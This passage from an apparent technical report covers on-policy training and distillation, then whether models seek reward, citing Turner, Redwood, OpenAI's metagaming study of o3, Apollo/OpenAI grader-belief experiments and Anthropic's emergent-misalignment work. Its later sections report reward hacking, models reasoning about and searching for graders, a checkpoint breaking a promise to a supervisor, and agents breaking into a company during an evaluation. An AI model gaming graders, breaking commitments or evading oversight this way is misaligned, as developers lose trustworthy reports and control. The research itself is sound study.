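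Swamy and colleagues found a different result in real training, using Pythia models that summarise posts. They trained one version with DPO on the human comparisons. For the other, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model, and applied DPO to the best and worst. Both versions used the same human data, optimiser and settings. The version trained on fresh samples had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher across a range of dataset sizes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for sampling added almost nothing, so the amount of sampled data does not explain the gap.

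They suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler task from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that suit a simple reward. To test this, they removed the difference in difficulty. Fresh samples then gained at most about 1 point with two-word summaries, and nothing when the reward was word overlap with a stored reference summary. Judging that overlap without seeing the reference is as hard as writing the summary.

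The result of the two-word test has another explanation. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better and the model has fewer ways to depart from the data. The overlap test avoids this problem, so it is more convincing. The argument about information applies only to learned rewards. In RLVR, fresh samples do add information, because a verifier that checks a new response supplies a fact that was in no dataset.

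*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports another test of forgetting. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal documents and mixed in chat responses to preserve the model's conversational skills. Responses written by Qwen3-8B itself preserved these skills better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B.

Example answers from an expert can supply a reward as well as text to imitate. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train a judge to tell reference answers from the model's answers, then use GRPO to train the model to produce answers that the judge takes for references. On four-digit multiplication, this matched training with a verifier. On a version of Countdown in which the model edits a Python file, SFT on the reference answers reached about 45 per cent, while the model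 trained with the largest judge overtook direct training with a verifier after 4,000 steps. Neither comparison is quite even, because the verifier runs were shorter and the reference answers contained no reasoning for SFT to copy.

On-policy training can't reinforce a response the model never writes. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which began with about a 3.5 per cent probability of producing it, made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which began at about 0.5 per cent, never learned it. Models first fine-tuned on data containing the quotation learned it quickly. SFT can make a response likely enough for on-policy training to reinforce, which is why developers usually run it first.

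### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In its older form, the teacher writes responses and the student fine-tunes on them, which is SFT with a machine as the expert. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The reward for a token is

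log π_teacher(yₜ | sₜ) − log π(yₜ | sₜ)

If the student chose a token with probability 0.5 and the teacher gives that token 0.05, the reward is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.30. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is log(0.6/0.2) = +1.10. Averaged over the student's choices, the reward is minus the KL divergence between the two models. On-policy distillation is therefore RLHF with the teacher as the reference model and the KL penalty as the only reward. Thinking Machines Lab notes that switching to on-policy distillation can take a one-line change in code that already has a KL penalty.

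The company used a discount factor of 0, as later papers report, so each token's return is only its own reward. According to its article, a higher discount factor would be more mathematically correct but did not improve results.

Suppose the student and the teacher both start with C half the time and G the other half. The student matches the teacher after C but diverges by 1 nat after G. With γ = 0, training corrects the text after G but doesn't change the probabilities of the first token. With γ = 1, the average return is 0 after C and −1 after G, so training also makes the student start with G less often, even though the teacher does so half the time. Both changes reduce the divergence over the whole response, so γ = 1 is correct for that objective.

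With γ = 0 and fresh samples, the average update at each position is exactly the gradient that reduces the divergence there. This is supervised learning on states the student visits. The method therefore uses on-policy samples, as reinforcement learning does, and has a target at every token, as SFT does.

As with the KL penalty in RLHF, the update can treat this reward as a fixed number and still be right on average. *OPD+* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shortcut fails for two other common measures of divergence. In experiments with those measures, accuracy on tool use fell to 0 per cent. Restoring the term that the shortcut leaves out raised accuracy to about 59 and 60 per cent, close to the usual method's 60 per cent.

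Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the developers of Qwen3:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher responses | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own replication, the company started from a Qwen3-8B base model that scored 60 per cent after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70 per cent. The company estimated that reaching the same score with more fine-tuning would have needed around 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, but that estimate extrapolates beyond the data. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the replication independent confirmation. The confirmation is narrow because the teacher was the finished Qwen3-8B,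 which Qwen had trained from the same base model.

The efficiency of distillation also depends on having a good teacher, which someone must train first. Without one, a developer still needs a verifier or a reward model. The teacher's scores are also not true advantages, because a teacher that prefers a different synonym lowers a token's score even though the choice has no effect on the answer. The scores can still assign credit sensibly. In one example, the student treated a riddle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning and not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists further weaknesses, including noisy updates and too little exploration.

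Distillation alone doesn't maximise a task reward, so Ramos and colleagues combined it with GRPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to work with long documents, using task rewards and a penalty for diverging from the larger Qwen3-32B. After an SFT stage and this combined training, the model's average score on RULER, a long-document benchmark, rose from 64.5 to 74.8, and its score on the longest texts rose from 11.0 to 44.5. Skipping the SFT stage gave a worse balance between long and short tasks.

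On-policy distillation has become a common stage in training large models. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek V4 uses it, and Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as using it or a close variant. The training library Miles supports it, either with the task reward set to zero or combined with reinforcement learning (LMSYS, 2026). In a first test with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and no task reward, the student learned the teacher's shorter reasoning without losing accuracy.

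### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Pretraining is behaviour cloning on a huge scale, with the writers of the text as the experts. One could turn it into reinforcement learning by having the model sample the next token and giving a reward of 1 if it matches the text, but this is clearly worse for direct prediction. If the model gives the actual token probability p, the average update is p · ∇ log p, compared with ∇ log p in ordinary pretraining. A token with a probability of 0.001 would get a thousandth of the usual update on average, and the model would need about 1,000 samples to produce it once.

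Reinforcement learning becomes useful if the model reasons before it predicts the next token. The text contains that token but not the reasoning that would lead to it, so the model has no reasoning to imitate. For example, the software can stop a textbook passage just before the result of a calculation, let the model write some reasoning and then compare its prediction with the printed result. Ordinary text then supplies the answers, without human labels. This takes much more computation than ordinary pretraining, which learns from every token in a single pass. Eight attempts of 500 tokens each use 4,000 generated tokens to learn about one token of text. It therefore makes sense to use this method only where reasoning helps, such as for the result of a sum but not for a stranger's surname.

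The reward can also be the log-probability of the actual text y after the reasoning z, so that every attempt receives an informative score. If one attempt raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.5, it scores log 2.5 = 0.92 above the prediction without reasoning. For a preceding text x, the gradient of the average log-probability is

E( log π(y | x, z) · ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z) )

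where the average is over sampled reasoning. The left-hand term is a policy gradient that trains the reasoning, and the right-hand term is ordinary next-token training on the text.

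## Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

In all the methods so far, a score determines how the training program changes a model's weights. It is tempting to add that the model tries to get a high score, and textbook definitions encourage this. Yang and colleagues write that the agent's ultimate goal is to learn a policy that maximises expected cumulative reward. A statement like this can mean three things:

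- The algorithm changes the weights so that expected reward rises.
- The trained model behaves as if it maximised reward, including in new situations.
- The model represents reward internally and aims at it.

Only the claim about the algorithm follows from the mathematics, and it holds only on average and for small steps. As shown earlier, GRPO increases a slightly different function of the success rate.

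The running example shows that a model can behave almost as if it maximised reward on a set of problems without representing reward. Suppose training has raised the probability of the careful method to 0.95. The model then earns 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77 on average, close to the maximum of 0.8. But its policy has only one parameter, which is too few to include a representation of reward. If a bug reversed the verifier's scores, the model would still choose the careful method 95 per cent of the time unless further training changed its behaviour. It would earn 0.23 on average, although it could earn 0.8 by always guessing.

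A large language model has billions of parameters, so it could represent reward and pursue it as a goal. Whether a particular model does so is an empirical question.

### The argument that models do not receive reward

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against treating reward as the model's goal, and Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates part of that argument.

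Reward is normally not in the model's input. The verifier runs after the response ends and passes its score to the training program. In the standard description of an MDP, the environment returns a reward to the agent, but "agent" there covers both the policy and the algorithm that trains it. In language-model training these are separate programs, and only the training program receives the score. Ringer imagines the process from the point of view of a conscious model, which wakes up with no memories, acts, falls unconscious and wakes up again slightly altered, without ever seeing a reward.

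When reward serves as a training signal, the score only scales an update after the model has written the response. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that the model would want.

The update strengthens the computations that led to the response. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot was recognising and grabbing rubbish at the time, training strengthens those habits, but it does not strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot had none. Ringer compares this with asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. Later generations eventually sit on command, although no dog was ever given a biscuit. The comparison is loose, since gradient descent alters one network instead of choosing among many, but in both cases an outside process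 uses the score to shape the learner.

Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward in training. Ringer cites CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Going to the coin and going right had both earned full reward in training. Turner adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing animals that aim to spread their genes.

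A model can therefore score highly without wanting reward. Turner also made a stronger prediction, that reward probably won't be the main aim of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that, given a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, reliably chooses the reward. He argues that a robot that cares about tidy rooms would not choose to become a reward optimizer, because it could foresee that seizing the reward button would train it to care about the button and leave the rooms untidy.

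Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that their conditions fail in practice, because they require the agent to explore options that a sensible agent never tries. If the theorems' conclusion held for people, a person's brain would force them to cross the world for a drug they had never taken.

Turner acknowledges limits to his stronger prediction. In a note added in 2023, he restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO. He had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, which is the case this report covers. He also concedes that training on many kinds of task might favour thoughts about reward, because they would help with tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets.

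Ringer goes further and concludes that a learned goal obviously won't be "get more reward", since the model never sees the reward. That does not follow, because a model can learn about graders from its pretraining text or from a grading script left among its files. Similarly, humans never observed the quantity that evolution selected for, but a biologist can learn about it from a book and could decide to pursue it. The premise that the model never sees the reward is also weaker for agents, since the coding agent from earlier sections reads test results that are nearly a copy of its reward.

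Neither essay implies that training is safe. If human raters approve of a misleading answer because they don't notice that it is misleading, the update makes such answers more likely, whether or not the model wants approval. Ringer accepts that training could also produce a model whose own goal happens to correlate with the score.

### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models have identical training scores. The first model's answers are explained by a tendency to solve problems, and the second's by a tendency to seek high scores. Both receive a mathematics problem whose correct answer is 84.

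| Situation | Model that likes solving problems | Model that wants high scores |
|---|---|---|
| The stored answer is 84 | Writes 84, scores 1 | Writes 84, scores 1 |
| The stored answer is wrongly 48, and the model can't tell | Writes 84, scores 0 | Writes 84, scores 0 |
| The stored answer is wrongly 48, in a file the model can read | Writes 84, scores 0 | Writes 48, scores 1 |
| There is no grader | Writes 84 | Hard to predict |

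If the grader is always right, training cannot separate a model whose goal is a high score from one whose goal is to do the task well, because the same responses serve both goals and get the same updates. The two models behave differently only when the grader is wrong and the model can tell. In those cases, training favours the model whose goal is a high score.

Cheating alone does not show which kind of model did it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term specification gaming for behaviour that meets the literal requirements of the training but not their intent. The coding agent that accepts only 29 February 2024 fits this definition. It might be trying to satisfy the grader, or it might have learned a habit of writing special cases when a test fails, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right.

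### Why training could still produce reward-seeking

Turner asks why an agent would think about reward early in training, any more than about the colour of the walls. The question is fair for a robot with random weights, but a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and cheating. Some of its sampled reasoning may therefore mention the grader before reinforcement learning has taught it anything. If that reasoning leads to better scores, the policy gradient strengthens it like any other.

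Guessing what a grader checks is also useful across mathematics, programming and essays, whereas a habit of checking leap years helps with very few tasks. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, builds on this idea and describes three kinds of motive that could each lead a model to score nearly perfectly in training. The model might aim at reward or something closely tied to it, have a hidden long-term aim that high scores help it achieve, or have a patchwork of narrower motives that work well together. Since the scores would be about the same, something else has to determine which kind emerges. Redwood considers reward-seeking plausible because it is one simple goal for every situation and needs no extra reasoning about long-term plans.

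That argument is about which solutions networks tend to find, and the mathematics of the policy gradient does not settle it. It also doesn't single out reward. For example, a model might aim at the reward for the whole episode or only at the return from its current action. The two are equal with one final reward and γ = 1, but they differ in on-policy distillation with γ = 0.

Redwood suggests an "honest test" of whether a model wants reward. Developers truthfully offer the model control over its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should take the offer. But it may not believe the developers, and training it on such tests could teach it to distrust them.

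### Models that reason about graders

The clearest sign that a model represents its grader is reasoning that mentions the grader. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. They compared versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training.

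Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developers intend. On these tests, the share of responses that mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over the run, although the training had included no tasks of this kind. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both alignment and capability tests. It also rose where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain why the model mentioned graders more often.

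The reasoning also depended on the model's incentives. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. The model discussed being evaluated more as training went on, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. This suggests that the model was not just repeating a phrase learned in training. The model also searched its files for a grader more often.

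It is less clear why the model did these things. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the model's reasoning did not directly show why it took a misaligned action. Although the reasoning often mentioned reward, the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change over the run in the test they examined most closely. A phrase such as "maximise the final reward" can express a goal or be a loose way of saying "do well". In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who examined o3 recalls that people dismissed the model as "just" seeking reward on the current episode, but the researcher concluded "we can't tell what it is".

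Later alignment training did not resolve the question. In a test where the model could falsify safety records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or just not to write down its reasoning about graders. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

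Models often state reasons for cheating, but those reasons don't always mention reward. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this as a sign that models often present their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Such a model might sincerely treat passing the tests as the task. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly concerned with how their scorer worked.

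*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises two findings from Anthropic about models' internal activity. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. These findings support the claim that models represent reward, but they do not show that models aim at it. A model can use a representation of the grader without having the grader's approval as its goal, just as a student who wants to learn also keeps the exam in mind.

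### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The two models in the thought experiment behave differently when the grader rewards something that users or developers don't want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created this situation by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts to change their beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and the developer's leadership prefers single ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then uses the quotation marks its grader rewards, beliefs about the grader must have influenced the code.

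Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models may recognise that as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users would prefer. The documents also have to give two authorities conflicting preferences. In early trials, where the documents covered only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

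Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training of that version, but the method could also be biased towards the grader. A constant bias would not explain a change during training, so comparisons between earlier and later models are the most informative.

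They applied the method to four checkpoints from the same o3 run, with 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. Preferences between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, those preferences should have shifted as well.

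A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
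| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. The condition in the right-hand column, where the model believed that admitting failure would be rewarded, also comes close to Turner's test for a reward optimizer. The model kept its promise 91 per cent of the time in that condition, although leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. The match isn't exact, because an honest model would also keep its promise, and the documents drew attention to honesty in both conditions.

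The results support the claim that the late checkpoint's behaviour follows expected reward in some new situations, but they do not show that reward is its ultimate goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid being retrained. A model that treats the grader's standard as the definition of good work could also behave this way. The finding is limited to certain tasks and to checkpoints without safety training, so it does not measure the behaviour of the o3 that OpenAI released.

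### Generalisation from reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that others had trained to exploit flawed tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents concerned harmless matters of style, so the training affected more than cheating. The difference between the models shows that learning to cheat does not always make a model seek reward strongly.

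*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) reported that a model which had learned to cheat in training also misbehaved in more serious ways in other settings. One possible explanation is that the model wanted reward. Another is that training on cheating strengthened a general willingness to break rules. Tests without any plausible grader would help to distinguish the two, because a general willingness to break rules would cause misbehaviour even there.

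Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the Anthropic study's tests on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour. Successful reward hacking remained very rare during the part of o3's training that they examined, so their result doesn't contradict the study. It shows that a model can reason a great deal about graders without misbehaving more broadly.

A partial remedy called inoculation prompting supports Turner's view of reward as a signal that shapes the model. During training, developers use the prompt to tell the model that the exploit is acceptable. The exploit still earns reward, but Højmark and colleagues report that the training then increases misbehaviour elsewhere by less. If so, what a model learns from a reward depends on the context in which it acted, as well as on the score. Højmark and colleagues add that the remedy can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

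### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, doubts that language models have goals. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that predicting the next token is not a real goal, because a prediction does not influence what comes next. Without a goal, he said, there is no right or wrong thing to do, so the model has no basis for learning from experience.

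This accurately describes pretraining, where the text is fixed in advance and a bad prediction changes none of the words that follow. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model's own tokens become part of the next state, an agent's commands change real files, and a verifier scores some responses higher than others.

The objection also relies on a weak inference from the training objective to the trained model. If the use of reward in training does not prove that a model wants reward, then the absence of a goal in next-token prediction does not prove that the model has no goals. People wrote much of the training text in pursuit of their own goals. For example, a model can better predict the next move in the record of a chess game if it represents that White is trying to win. A model that plays the moves it predicts will then tend to play winning moves, so a prompt can give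 it something that works like a goal for the length of a game.

Sutton's point about experience is harder to answer, because the agent in his textbook keeps learning from the consequences of its actions, while a deployed language model usually has fixed weights. The model can react to a failed test within an episode because the result is in its context. Once that context is gone, the failure has no effect on the model unless developers save the episode and train on it.
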